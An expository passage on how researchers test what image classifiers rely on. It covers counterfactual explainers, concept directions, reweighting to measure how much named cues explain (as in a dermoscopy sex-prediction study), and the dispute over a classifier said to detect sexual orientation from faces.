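|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 37.8% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.3% |
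| SCE | 94.0% | 100% | 69.6% |

DiME flipped the classifier's answer in almost nine out of ten attempts, but few of those flips carried over to the second network, and they hardly helped to correct the classifier. A high flip rate is therefore poor evidence that an explainer has found the right attribute. The gain in accuracy after correction is more convincing, because it is measured on test pictures without the planted link. But a simulated user with access to the right answers made the corrections, so real users might improve the classifier less.

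SCE also searches for several different explanations of the same answer. For a classifier of blond hair, it produced one picture with darker hair and another with more masculine features, which showed that the classifier had linked hair colour with gender. A single counterfactual might not have revealed this.

Some methods test only attributes that have names. Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, gave sample pictures to a vision-language model, which listed attributes from general to specific, such as "beard" and then "goatee". An image editor applied each attribute, and the researchers measured the effect on the classifier. To save time, they tested specific versions of an attribute only if the general one had a strong effect. They report a wider range of attributes than StylEx for plants and retinas, and nobody has to interpret the results because each attribute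 already has a name. But the method cannot find a signal the classifier relies on if that signal isn't on the list.

### Directions inside a network

Researchers can also search the features a network computes instead of a generator's settings. To make a concept vector for headwear, for example, they collect pictures with and without headwear and find the direction in which the two sets' features differ. They shift a picture's features in that direction and check whether the classifier's output changes.

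A concept vector requires labelled examples, but the label need not describe anything visible. If researchers know which phone took each photograph, they can find a direction for the phone and test whether classifier P relies on it. Ramos and colleagues showed that many encoders hold enough information about the camera to make this possible. However, someone has to suspect the phone before they can test for it.

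A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild an encoder's features from a large set of directions, using only a few for each picture. A direction may correspond to something recognisable, such as trains. People usually name a direction by looking at the pictures in which it is strongest, but those pictures don't show whether a particular classifier uses it.

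Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, describe a way to check what a classifier relies on. They studied a classifier that told freight cars from passenger cars, using a public set of 6,144 directions for the image encoder CLIP. They fitted a linear formula that predicted the classifier's output from a small number of directions. Then they changed one direction at a time, generated the corresponding picture, and gave it to the real classifier. They counted a flip only if the classifier's answer changed and remeasuring the picture confirmed that the intended direction had moved. They ranked the directions by the number of flips.

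The strongest direction across the whole dataset represented "trains", which could not help distinguish two kinds of railway car. The ranking instead picked out rail tracks, with 40 confirmed flips, and graffiti. Other researchers had already reported graffiti as a false cue for freight cars, but not rail tracks. After a correction based on the tracks, accuracy averaged over the groups rose from 96.4% to 97.2%.

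The pictures also showed that the automatic names were misleading. Changing the direction named "bin" altered the body of the railway car, and the direction named "tracks" corresponded to a central view along a receding track rather than rails in general. Lists of named concepts therefore need checking against pictures, even when the names seem obvious.

Bender and colleagues' check with the real classifier is a strong safeguard. The linear formula might pick out headwear for P because headwear varies with P's answers, but adding headwear without changing the camera pattern would not change P's answer, so the headwear direction would drop out of the ranking. The safeguard fails if the generator adds the pattern along with the headwear, because P's answer would change and the headwear direction would have moved as intended.

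### Describing two sets of pictures in words

RadDiff (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University system built from several existing models, compares two sets of chest X-rays and produces sentences about how they differ. It takes 20 images from each set, generates a short report on each image, and passes the images and reports to a language model, which proposes differences. Another model measures how well each proposed sentence matches every image in both sets. The sentence's score is its average match in the first set minus its average match in the second, for example 0.31 − 0.24 = 0.07. The highest-scoring sentences go back to the language model for further rounds, along with enlarged parts of the images.

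Shen and colleagues tested RadDiff on 57 pairs of image sets with known differences that radiologists had approved. A language model graded the output, giving half credit for partial matches. RadDiff's top-ranked sentence scored 47%, compared with 2% for VisDiff, an earlier system designed for ordinary pictures. On the 13 hardest pairs, RadDiff scored 23%.

They then used it on real questions, such as how the X-rays of pneumonia patients who died in hospital differed from those of patients who survived. The X-rays of patients who died showed more tubes and catheters, and more widespread signs of lung disease. The tubes are a visible feature that comes from treatment, and a classifier that predicts death could rely on them as a shortcut.

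Shen and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict race and compared the X-rays it most confidently labelled "White" with those it most confidently labelled "Asian". The descriptions of the first set mentioned the position of catheters and breathing tubes, while seven of the top ten descriptions of the second concerned normal findings, such as well-expanded lungs. The researchers concluded that confounds unrelated to biology largely explain such predictions.

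This conclusion goes further than the evidence. RadDiff describes how two sets of pictures differ, but it doesn't change a picture to find out what the classifier used. In the earlier example of 1,000 photographs, P labels 500 "A" because they contain the camera pattern. Headwear appears in 340 of those 500 and in only 160 of the 500 that P labels "B". A program that compared the two sets would correctly report a difference in headwear, even though P doesn't use headwear to label the pictures.

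The test also could not measure how well RadDiff finds imperceptible signals. Shen and colleagues sorted the X-rays into sets based on radiologists' reports, so every correct answer was something a radiologist could see and put into words.

### How an explainer can report the wrong cue

Explanations are for people, so their designers have good reason to prefer changes that people can understand, but a classifier may rely on a faint combination of unrelated pixels. Bender and colleagues argue in their 2025 comparison that a clear change to one feature is more useful than such a combination. They also insist that a poor-looking picture that reveals what a classifier uses is better than an attractive one that does not.

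Some methods deliberately remove such signals. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines a counterfactual as a change that people can perceive, and uses a diffusion model to "filter out high-frequency, semantically meaningless noise". Qiao, Liu and colleagues also penalise changes to features that vary with the label but do not determine it, although they accept that the classifier may rely on these features. If a classifier is supposed to recognise members of A by their faces but relies on headwear, this penalty would make the method less likely to show the headwear. The method is therefore a poor choice for finding shortcuts, though it may produce sensible advice about how to change a picture.

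In SCE, the bias is less direct. Bender and colleagues guide the search with a smoother copy of the classifier, trained partly on adversarially altered images. Such training makes a network less sensitive to small changes, so the copy probably responds less than the original to a faint signal. The sparsity score for faces also uses 40 named attributes, such as smiling and blond hair, which don't include a camera pattern.

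The non-adversarial rate doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) uses a similar score to exclude flips caused by imperceptible noise. The score excludes noise that fools only one network, but Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with misleading labels showed that different networks can learn the same faint signals. A second network that imitated P would probably learn the camera pattern too, so changing the pattern would flip both networks' predictions. In their study of railway cars, Bender and colleagues acknowledge that a change without clear meaning can score well if it carries over between the networks that compute the scores.

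Reporting the wrong signal is more harmful than missing one. Suppose a generator trained on the 1,000 photographs has a setting that makes a picture look more typical of A. Raising the setting could add both headwear and the camera pattern. P's output would rise because of the pattern, but a panel would see the headwear appear and conclude that P relied on it. Lang and colleagues chose StylEx partly because its settings tend to separate changes that other generators combine, which makes this mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out.

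Names can mislead in the same way. If a direction in an encoder responded to the longer focal lengths typical of football photographs, an automatic naming program could label it "football".

Two checks would catch many of these errors. The simpler one is to run a picture through the generator without requesting any change, which serves the same purpose as a sham edit. If P's answer changes anyway, the generator has destroyed or added something that P uses. In its default form, the diffusion method that Bender and colleagues used for the railway cars can rebuild the original exactly, but an alternative form they used in a few other tests smooths away some fine detail.

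The other check is to subtract the original picture from the counterfactual and add only the coarse part of the difference back to the original. The coarse part contains most of a hat but almost none of a fine camera pattern. If adding it doesn't change P's output, the visible hat was not enough to explain the flip. If H's output changes, the hat remains a good explanation for H.

A classifier can be corrected without naming the signal it relies on. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) have a person or program compare each counterfactual with the original and decide whether the feature that should determine the label has changed. If it hasn't, they add the counterfactual to the training data with the original label. For P, a person would see the same face in both pictures and keep the label "A",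 and retraining on many such pairs should make P rely less on the camera pattern. This works only if the explainer changes that pattern, which methods that filter out faint changes may not do.

### Tests with planted signals

The best test of an explainer is to plant a signal that people can't see, confirm that a classifier relies on it, and check the explainer's output. The planted cues in the studies by Bender's group are a poor substitute because most are easy to see. They include the copyright tag, a background that varies in brightness, and the jet of water from a fireboat. For the fireboats, the researchers used one of the sparse autoencoder's directions to select the training pictures, so they knew the autoencoder could represent the cue.

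The tissue slides come closer to a realistic test. In the training data, all the cancerous samples came from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another, so a classifier could tell them apart by differences in staining or scanners. SCE's gain was 22.0%, compared with 69.6% for the copyright tag. The gain may be smaller because acquisition traces are harder to expose, but the images and the task also differed. Staining differences can be plainly visible, so we can't tell from this result whether SCE found an imperceptible trace.

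A better test could reuse the photographs that Stojnić and colleagues recompressed to link compression setting with object class. Researchers could keep the settings whose differences people fail to detect in a large enough test, add a visible cue that varies with the class, and train a classifier to ignore that cue by balancing it in the training data. They could then run StylEx or a diffusion method on separate pictures where the visible cue and the compression setting occur together. A good explainer would produce pairs that look identical but differ in their compression traces. The explainer would have failed if the pairs differed in the visible cue and viewers named that cue as the reason for the classifier's answer.

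## How much of a classifier's accuracy do the named cues explain?

An explainer such as StylEx can list cues that change a classifier's output, but the list doesn't show how much of the classifier's accuracy depends on them. Researchers can measure this by balancing, which means reweighting or resampling the data so that the cues no longer vary with the label, and then checking how far the accuracy falls. Suppose a classifier's AUC is 0.80 before balancing. If it falls to 0.52, an imperceptible signal can explain little of the performance. If it falls only to 0.75, most of the performance seems to come from something other than those cues.

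### Balancing headwear

In the earlier example of 1,000 photographs, headwear appears in 400 of the 500 photographs of A and 100 of the 500 photographs of B. To balance headwear across the two groups, we weight each photograph by 1/P(group | headwear). Of the 500 photographs with headwear, 80% are of A and 20% are of B, so each A photograph gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and each B photograph gets 1/0.2 = 5. Without headwear, each A photograph gets 5 and each B photograph gets 1.25.

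| Photographs | Number | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with headwear | 400 | 1.25 | 500 |
| A without headwear | 100 | 5 | 500 |
| B with headwear | 100 | 5 | 500 |
| B without headwear | 400 | 1.25 | 500 |

Headwear is now equally common in both groups. The classifiers don't change, because the weights only affect how much each photograph counts towards the score. Classifier H, which relies on headwear, is right about the photographs of A with headwear and B without it. Those photographs have 1,000 of the total weight of 2,000, so its accuracy falls from 80% to 50%. Classifier P, which relies on the faint camera pattern, is right about 80% of the photographs in every row, so its accuracy stays at 80%.

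To turn the fall into a share of performance, we can divide it by the largest fall possible:

share explained = (original AUC − balanced AUC) / (original AUC − 0.5)

Headwear explains 100% of H's performance and none of P's. For classifier C, which uses both cues equally, balancing headwear lowers the AUC from 0.896 to 0.725, so headwear explains 43%. The camera pattern would also explain 43%, but the two cues together would explain 100%, because balancing both would lower the AUC to 0.5. The shares that cues explain separately therefore don't have to add up to the share they explain together.

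P's result depends on headwear and phones being unrelated within each group. Suppose that people who wear headwear also tend to own the phone that leaves the pattern. In A, the pattern appears in 360 of the 400 photographs with headwear and 40 of the 100 without. In B, it appears in 60 of the 100 with headwear and 40 of the 400 without. The pattern still appears in 400 A photographs and 100 B photographs, so P still scores 80% before balancing. After balancing, P correctly classifies 90% of the A photographs with headwear and 40% of those without, and 40% of the B photographs with headwear and 90% of those without, which averages 65%. By the formula, headwear would account for half of P's performance, although P ignores headwear. If the pattern appeared in exactly the photographs with headwear, the share would be 100%.

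Balancing a cue also removes the effect of anything correlated with it, so it can show only how much of the classifier's performance the cue could explain. To show that the classifier uses the cue, researchers have to change it in the pictures.

### Predicting sex from close-up pictures of skin

In *DREAM*, Gadgil, DeGrave and colleagues (2025) applied balancing to a classifier that predicts a patient's sex from dermoscopic images, which are magnified pictures of moles and other skin marks. These images rarely include a face, fingers or any other obvious clue to the patient's sex. The researchers asked whether such classifiers rely on "AI-specific signals", meaning image attributes that only machines can detect. They posted the first version on the medical preprint server medRxiv in April 2024, and Stanford's *All Publications* page still lists the work as a preprint.

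The first version used images from the ISIC archive, which hospitals around the world contribute to, with 45,924 images for training and 23,461 from different sites for testing. Using different sites made it unlikely that the same patient appeared in both sets, and harder for the classifier to benefit from one hospital's habits. The average AUC over five training runs was 0.782.

The search for cues began with the patients' records. Diagnoses were only weakly related to sex, and some of the links reversed direction between the training and test hospitals. The link with age was more consistent, with patients over 60 more often men in both sets.

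The researchers then sorted the images into 20 clusters of similar-looking pictures and compared the cluster the classifier most often labeled male with the one it most often labeled female. Hair was far more common in the "male" cluster. GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images, identified the same difference.

They also used an image generator to make 1,000 pairs of artificial pictures of skin. The classifier gave one picture in each pair a probability above 95% of being female and the other a probability below 5%. The researchers kept differences that appeared in the same direction in several pairs, and a dermatologist confirmed them. The final list had seven cues: age, hair, redness, pigmentation, gel on the skin, rulers, and stickers that mark the place of interest.

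The archive had no labels for most of these cues. For each cue, the researchers labelled 1,000 test images by hand, trained a separate network to detect the cue, and used it to label the rest. They then used logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating probabilities, to predict sex from the cues and calculate a weight for each one.

The seven cues together explained about 44% of the classifier's performance, and hair alone explained about 37%. Balancing all seven lowered the AUC from 0.782 to about 0.66, and balancing hair alone lowered it to about 0.68. The 2025 revision puts the total for skin images at about 42%. It also applies the method to chest X-rays, where the named cues explained only about 15% of a classifier's ability to predict race.

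Hair is the most important named cue. It is a plainly visible bodily signal, and men's skin tends to have more of it, though shaving makes it partly a social cue too. Age, redness and rulers made smaller contributions. Pigmentation, gel and stickers explained almost nothing, but only two of the 23,461 test images contained a sticker, so the sticker result doesn't show whether the classifier had learned to use them.

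Gadgil and colleagues also showed why the ability to detect sex can make a diagnostic program less reliable. They trained classifiers to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, on data in which it was more common in one sex, then tested them on data in which it was more common in the other. When the odds ratio between being female and having melanoma was 0.5 in training and 2 in testing, the AUC was 6% lower than when there was no link. More extreme reversals lowered it much more. The odds ratio ranged from 0.475 to 1.185 across the archive's sources, so the link also reverses in real data, though less sharply than in that experiment.

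### What could the other 56% be?

The classifier still had an AUC of about 0.66 after balancing. That performance could reflect anything the researchers' measurements of the seven cues did not capture, so it is not necessarily due to a signal people cannot see.

The accuracy that the named cues don't explain could come partly from visible cues that nobody listed. The researchers dropped any difference they saw in only one or two of the generated pairs, and about 60% of the generator's starting points never produced a pair. An earlier audit of five skin-cancer classifiers by several of the same researchers found that they relied partly on the texture of the surrounding skin and on colour balance, neither of which is among the seven cues. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which found a previously unreported potential shortcut in a popular collection of skin pictures, mentions hue and saturation as properties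 that researchers rarely audit. The body part shown could also be a cue, if men and women tend to have moles photographed in different places.

A listed cue can also be measured too coarsely. The researchers recorded whether hair was present, but a classifier could use its thickness or density. If men's visible hairs are thicker on average, images of men's and women's skin would still differ after balancing for the presence of hair.

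A classifier may also use combinations of cues. Suppose half the people in A wear both headwear and glasses and the other half wear neither, while half the people in B wear only headwear and the other half wear only glasses. Each cue is then equally common in both groups. An ordinary logistic regression adds up the separate effects of the cues, so it would show no difference between the groups to balance. A classifier could still be right every time by checking whether a person wears both or neither, but the formula would attribute 0% of its performance to headwear and glasses.

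The 44% is also uncertain, because some of it may come from signals that people cannot see. If men's skin has a faint texture that correlates with hair, balancing hair would remove part of that texture's contribution, just as balancing headwear removed part of P's. The hair detector was trained on images of men and women, so if the men had more hair, it could have learned to treat other signs of male skin as evidence of hair. Balancing its outputs would then remove those signs too. Imperceptible signals could therefore contribute more or less than the remaining 56%.

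*AI alignment in medical imaging* says that nobody knows exactly how models predict demographic groups from medical images, and suggests that they may rely on proxies related to the imaging. Such a proxy could be an obvious difference in exposure or a faint trace of the scanner, so people may be able to see the cue even though nobody has identified it. To show that people can't see the remaining signal in the skin images, researchers would have to test them on the balanced images, after practice and with enough judgments to detect even a slight ability to tell the groups apart. The first version of the dermoscopy study reports no such test.

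### How labelling errors create a false remainder

Even when a cue explains all of a classifier's accuracy, small errors in labelling the cue can make much of that accuracy seem unexplained. H, for example, uses only headwear. Suppose the person labelling the photographs is wrong about headwear 10% of the time, whether or not it is present, and equally often for A and B. Of the 400 members of A with headwear, 360 are labelled correctly. Of the 100 without it, 10 are labelled as having it. The records therefore show 370 members of A with headwear and 130 without, and the reverse for B.

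We can balance the photographs only by what was recorded, giving each set of 130 as much weight as each set of 370. But 40 of the 130 members of A recorded without headwear are actually wearing it, and H correctly labels all 40 as "A". H is right about 40 of these 130 (31%) and 360 of the 370 members of A in the other set (97%), which averages 64%. The result for B is the same.

| Labelling errors | H's AUC after balancing | Share credited to headwear | False remainder |
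|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| 2% | 0.54 | 88% | 12% |
| 5% | 0.58 | 73% | 27% |
| 10% | 0.64 | 53% | 47% |

The effect is large because the errors are concentrated where the weights are highest. Photographs that go against the usual link between headwear and group are rare, so a few mislabelled ones make up a large share of them. Adding more photographs would not help, since the same proportion would be mislabelled. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) showed a similar problem in psychological studies that statistically control for a badly measured trait: larger samples can make researchers more likely to mistake the trait's remaining influence for a real effect.

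The detectors in the dermoscopy study had an AUC of about 0.95. That corresponds to errors in about 12% of images if images with and without the cue are equally common and their scores follow two bell curves of equal width. We can't apply the table's last row to the skin images, because hair is less closely tied to sex in those images than headwear is to group in the table's example, and the detectors may make different errors for men and women. But errors on this scale could plausibly account for a substantial part of the 56%.

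Researchers can check this by having two people independently label a sample of images and settle their disagreements, then using the labels to estimate the detector's error rate for each sex. From those rates, they can calculate how large the remainder would be if the listed cues explained everything. In the headwear example, an error rate of 10% would produce an expected remainder of 47%, so only a remainder clearly above 47% would call for another explanation.

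### Matching people, or removing the cue before the photograph

Researchers can also match photographs instead of weighting them, pairing each member of A with a member of B who has the same cue. For headwear, matching leaves only 400 of the 1,000 photographs. Weighting uses them all, but unequal weights make the result noisier. The weighted photographs give about as precise a result as 640 equally weighted ones, according to a common formula that divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights.

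Both methods work poorly when a cue is very closely tied to the group. If 490 members of A and 10 members of B wore headwear, matching would leave 40 photographs and weighting would leave the equivalent of about 78. If nobody in B wore it, neither method could work. Adding more cues also makes matches scarce. Seven yes-or-no cues have 128 combinations, and each combination that occurs must include people from both groups. The same problem arises when studies that predict race from X-rays control for body mass and disease.

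Matching can still settle whether a difference comes from who is in the data. Glocker and colleagues resampled the test sets for chest X-ray classifiers to correct for statistical differences between groups of patients. This removed the disparities that other researchers had reported in how well classifiers recognised X-rays with no finding, but a disparity in detecting pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) remained for Black patients. The first result suggests that the earlier disparities came from the make-up of the test data. The disparity in detecting pleural effusion needs another explanation.

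Varying a confound can be more informative than removing it once. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) did this with heart ultrasound, using 433,469 videos from one health system and 99,909 from another to test how confounding variables affected predictions of age, race and sex. It concluded that confounders mediate these predictions. In the A/B example, a researcher could choose test photographs so that headwear appears in 50% of each group, then in 80% of A and 20% of B, then in 95% of A and 5% of B. H would score 50%, 80% and 95%, while P would stay at 80% as long as phones remained unrelated to headwear within each group.

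Researchers can sometimes remove a cue before taking the picture, as in standardised portraits. This avoids labelling errors, because nobody has to record afterwards who wore headwear. But if a studio photographs everyone without headwear and with one camera, the phones' pattern disappears along with the headwear, and H and P both fall to 50%. It would be better to photograph each person twice with their own phone, once with headwear and once without. For skin images, a doctor could take pictures with the same instrument before and after removing the ruler and the gel. Hair is harder, since shaving can leave stubble or redness, and redness was another of the seven cues.

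### Shortcuts that replace one another

Developers can also balance the training data and train a new classifier. This may repair a faulty classifier, but it doesn't measure what the old one used, because the new one can learn a different cue.

To look for more cues, Gadgil and colleagues retrained their sex classifier on images selected with a hair detector, so that each sex had 9,230 images with hair and 11,190 without. When they repeated the cluster comparison, hair no longer stood out. Instead, the cluster that the classifier most often called male had more stickers. The type and colour of stickers can vary between hospitals, so a sticker can indicate which hospital an image came from, and the proportion of men may differ between hospitals.

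The original classifier may already have used stickers, but the much stronger effect of hair may have hidden the difference. Or the classifier may have started using stickers only when hair stopped helping. Adding stickers to the same images and comparing how much each classifier's output changes could distinguish these explanations.

The second possibility is a known problem. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes a 2023 finding called the Whac-a-Mole effect, in which reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut increases its reliance on another. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a way to reduce several shortcuts at once in transformers, starts from the same finding. Training works by reducing errors, so a network that already does well with headwear gains less accuracy by learning the camera pattern. Once headwear stops predicting the group, the errors return, and learning the camera pattern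 is the best remaining way to reduce them.

The replacement cue can be worse than the original, for example if the two groups start using similar phones but still wear different headwear. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that researchers normally test a repair by measuring accuracy on data without the shortcut they removed, which confirms only that the network avoids that shortcut. A classifier that had switched from headwear to the camera pattern would pass this test with 80% accuracy.

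Editing the training pictures has the same weakness. In theory, a network that gives the same answer after every possible change to every shortcut can depend only on the features that matter. *Peel, Don't Whack* argues that no set of edits achieves this in practice, because real data contain several shortcuts and any set covers only some of them. It also cites a proof that the training data alone are not, in general, enough to identify the shortcuts, because two accounts of how the data arose can predict the same data but disagree about which feature will remain reliable. The A/B photographs are a small example, since their counts are the same whether fashions or phones are about to change.

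*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five methods of correcting classifiers that rely on shortcuts, using little data and a very strong link between the shortcut and the label. Four of the methods require labels showing which pictures contain the shortcut. People often cannot label enough pictures by hand, and an automatic tool that groups pictures by their saliency maps worked poorly when the features were complex or exceptions to the link were very rare. The fifth method, which adds counterfactual images to the training data, does not need these labels and improved accuracy most consistently. Bender helped to develop it, so an independent comparison would be useful.

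They also found that developers had trouble choosing between corrected versions of a classifier. The validation data contained the same strong link as the training data, so very few pictures went against it. If headwear appeared in 98% of A and 2% of B, about two people in a validation set of 100 would go against the link, and a developer would have to judge from those two photographs whether a correction had worked.

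## What did classifiers of sexual orientation and politics read from faces?

The best-known dispute over what an image classifier relies on concerns a 2018 paper by Wang and Kosinski of Stanford University, *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation from facial images*. Using photographs from a dating website, they argued that gay and straight people differ slightly in the shape of their faces, and that a classifier can detect differences too subtle for people to see. Three critics accepted that the classifier did better than guessing, but argued that it was probably responding to makeup, glasses, beards and camera angles.

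### The claim about facial structure

Wang and Kosinski used 35,326 photographs of white Americans from public dating profiles. They predicted sexual orientation from features extracted by VGG-Face, an existing network trained to recognise the same person in different photographs. They also predicted it from only the positions of points along the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face. People judged the same photographs for comparison. All the figures in the table are AUCs.

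| Who or what judged | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People, one photograph | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Network, one photograph | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Network, five photographs of each person | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Positions of facial points, five photographs | 0.85 | 0.70 |

An AUC of 0.91 does not mean that the classifier labels 91% of people correctly. In *Author Note*, an online reply to critics last updated in 2022, Kosinski and Wang give the example of 1,000 men, 70 of whom are gay. The 100 men such a classifier ranks as most likely to be gay would include 47 gay men and 53 straight men. Kosinski and Wang blur the distinction themselves when they compare the 91% with the 93% accuracy of calling everyone straight.

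To see what the classifier responded to, Wang and Kosinski averaged the faces it rated most likely to belong to gay or straight people. The gay men's average face had a narrower jaw, a longer nose and a larger forehead than the straight men's, while the lesbians' had a larger jaw and a smaller forehead than the straight women's. Wang and Kosinski linked this to prenatal hormone theory, which holds that exposure to male hormones before birth affects both sexual orientation and face shape. They were proposing a bodily signal, in the terms used for the retina, and in their note they called the differences "imperceptible to humans".

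The average faces also showed plain social cues. The lesbians wore less eye makeup and higher necklines than the straight women. Straight men and lesbians more often wore baseball caps, which left a shadow on the forehead. These two groups also had the smaller foreheads, but a cap pulled down over the hairline could make a forehead look smaller, so caps may explain part of the apparent difference in bone structure.

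### Makeup, glasses and the angle of a selfie

*Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, a critique by Google researchers Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell and Princeton psychologist Todorov, draws on a survey of 8,000 Americans. The survey asked 77 yes-or-no questions about appearance and habits, and also asked about gender and sexual orientation.

A rule that used only eyeshadow to guess which of two women was a lesbian was right 63% of the time. It picked the woman without eyeshadow if just one of them wore it, and otherwise picked at random. The expected score of such a rule is 50% plus half the difference between the groups, so eyeshadow must have been about 26 percentage points more common among the straight women. Adding six questions, about makeup, lipstick, long hair, short hair, liking how one looks in glasses and working outdoors, raised the score to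 70%. The network had reached 71% from one photograph. Height was a real bodily difference between the groups, but it was almost useless for guessing. About 10% of the lesbians and 5% of the straight women were taller than five feet nine, but guessing that the taller woman was the lesbian was right only 51% of the time.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give no such score for men, so their survey doesn't show that grooming could account for the 0.81. It does offer alternatives to Wang and Kosinski's hormonal explanations for the gay men's fainter beards and the straight men's darker skin. Men attracted only to women were 35% more likely than other men to have a beard, moustache or goatee, but the difference disappeared among men in their forties, which fashion explains better than biology. Men attracted only to women were also 29% more likely to work outdoors, where people get tanned.

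Camera angle could explain the differences in shape. A photograph taken from below makes the chin look larger, the nose shorter and the forehead smaller, and one taken from above does the opposite. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest that straight men tend to hold the camera low and straight women tend to hold it high. As this would predict, the nostrils in the average faces were more prominent for straight men than for gay men and less prominent for straight women than for lesbians.

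The survey shows that visible cues are available, but does not show that the network used them. Its respondents were not the people in the photographs, and two predictors can both reach 70% using different information, as the invented classifiers H and P did with headwear and the camera pattern.

### How Kosinski and Wang answered

Kosinski and Wang accept that gay and straight people differ in grooming, but maintain that they also differ in facial structure. They point out that VGG-Face had learned to recognise people across many photographs, which should favour features that makeup and camera angle do not change. The network does not fully meet this reasonable expectation. Tom White of Victoria University in New Zealand found that its features were enough to tell happy faces from neutral ones 92% of the time, and to pick out the faces turned to the right without a mistake in 576 test images.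 A recognition network only has to place two pictures of one person closer together than pictures of different people, which it can do even if its features also record expression.

The classifier got similar results on Facebook photographs, so a quirk of the dating site is unlikely to explain everything. But people choose their Facebook pictures too. Heat maps showed that the classifier responded to the face and not the background, so it wasn't using scenery, but it could still have relied on glasses, beards or makeup.

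The outline of the face is better evidence. Classification from the outline gave an AUC of 0.75 for men and 0.63 for women, and eyeshadow can hardly affect the outline. However, camera angle can change it, and a beard may hide the jaw or make it look larger.

Prenatal hormone theory would fit Kosinski and Wang's results just as well if the classifier had used only grooming. They give most weight to the agreement between their results and the theory. But they say the theory also predicts gender-atypical preferences, and they describe the makeup and clothes in the photographs as gender-atypical.

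Their last answer is that even if the differences are entirely a matter of grooming and lifestyle, people could still be exposed, because many such choices are unconscious. This is right, so the 2018 study's warning about privacy does not depend on its claim about faces.

### Does beating human judges make a signal invisible?

The title of the 2018 study compares the network with people. The network could be more accurate than people without using any cue they can't see, because people may see a cue and weigh it badly.

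The invented program H relies on headwear alone and picks the member of A from a pair 80% of the time. A judge who notices every hat but relies on hats in only half the pairs, and on something irrelevant such as a smile in the rest, will be right 65% of the time. Another judge, who takes headwear as a sign of A in 60% of the pairs and as a sign of B in the other 40%, will be right 56% of the time. That is close to the 0.54 that people scored for women, even though this judge has seen everything the program uses.

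There is some evidence that people misuse information in this task. In a 2010 study by Olivola and Todorov, people assumed that about 90% of the population is straight, but called only 60% of the people in the photographs straight. Kosinski and Wang themselves write that people may have a "limited ability to detect or interpret the cues", but the cues would be imperceptible only if people failed to detect them.

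In a fairer test, people would only record glasses, makeup, beards and camera angle, and a formula would weigh these cues to make the prediction. If the formula predicted as accurately as the network, we would not need an invisible signal to explain the network's accuracy.

The two sides also disagree about how well people can judge sexual orientation from standardised portraits. Kosinski and Wang report that their judges did no better than people in earlier studies who saw carefully controlled pictures, and infer that the dating photographs were not unusually revealing. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite several studies in which people shown controlled pictures did no better than chance. They add that people in one early study recognised gay men with about 58% accuracy from Facebook pictures the men had posted themselves, but only 52% from pictures posted by friends. If that difference is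 reliable, much of what people pick up comes from how someone chooses to appear, though this doesn't show what a network picks up.

### Leuner's replication

*A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2018), a master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, repeated the work with 20,910 dating photographs from many countries. Leuner added a classifier that was given only heavily blurred faces.

| What the classifier received | Men | Women |
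|---|---|---|
| The face | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Positions of facial points | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| The face blurred to 5 by 5 pixels | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| The face, with facial hair balanced | 0.67 | Not tested |
| The face, with glasses balanced | 0.67 | Not tested |

Leuner calls these figures accuracies in his abstract but AUCs in his results. He describes turning each prediction into a label and then calculating the AUC from the labels, which gives the ordinary accuracy when the groups are of equal size. But he also says that the score does not depend on the cut-off, which is true only of a normal AUC. If the figures are accuracies, the AUCs for the full face would be about 0.75 for men and 0.85 for women, assuming that the scores follow two bell curves of equal width. His figures can therefore be compared with one another, but not safely with those of Wang and Kosinski.

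Leuner's classifiers did better with women than with men, the reverse of the original 2018 result. He suggests that some straight transgender women in his collection may account for the higher scores for women. In his data, the eyes were the most informative part of the face and the outline was among the least informative, although it had been among the most informative in 2018. If the classifiers had mainly detected an effect of prenatal hormones on the jaw, the outline should have been more informative.

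Leuner's data also had a serious confound. All the pictures of straight people came from one general dating site, while more than 90% of the pictures he downloaded of gay men and lesbians came from two other sites, one for each group. He notes that websites may compress pictures differently and leave traces that a network can easily detect. The sites' users may also have come from different countries, and he did not balance the data for ethnicity.

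Fine compression traces and camera noise can hardly survive when software averages a face down to 25 coloured squares, so a classifier doesn't need them to reach the scores of 0.63 and 0.72 on the blurred pictures. But lipstick still reddens the lower squares, a beard darkens them, and a fringe or the shadow of a cap darkens the top row. Skin tone, lighting and a website's colour processing affect all 25. Leuner describes the blurred pictures as free of information about the shape of the features, but a narrow face probably leaves more hair or background in the corner squares than a wide one. A classifier given only the average colour barely beat guessing, so the arrangement of light and colour seems to have mattered as well as the overall tone. Brightness, makeup or hairstyle could explain the result at least as well as bone structure. The result also doesn't show what the full-face classifier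 used, because Leuner trained a new classifier on the blurred pictures.

Balancing for facial hair hardly changed the score for men, so the presence of a beard is not necessary for the prediction. Balancing for glasses was a weak test for men, because 20% of both gay and straight men in this collection wore them, which left almost no difference to remove. Among women the difference was large (20% of lesbians and 4% of straight women), but too few straight women wore glasses for Leuner to run the test. He did not run this kind of test for makeup.

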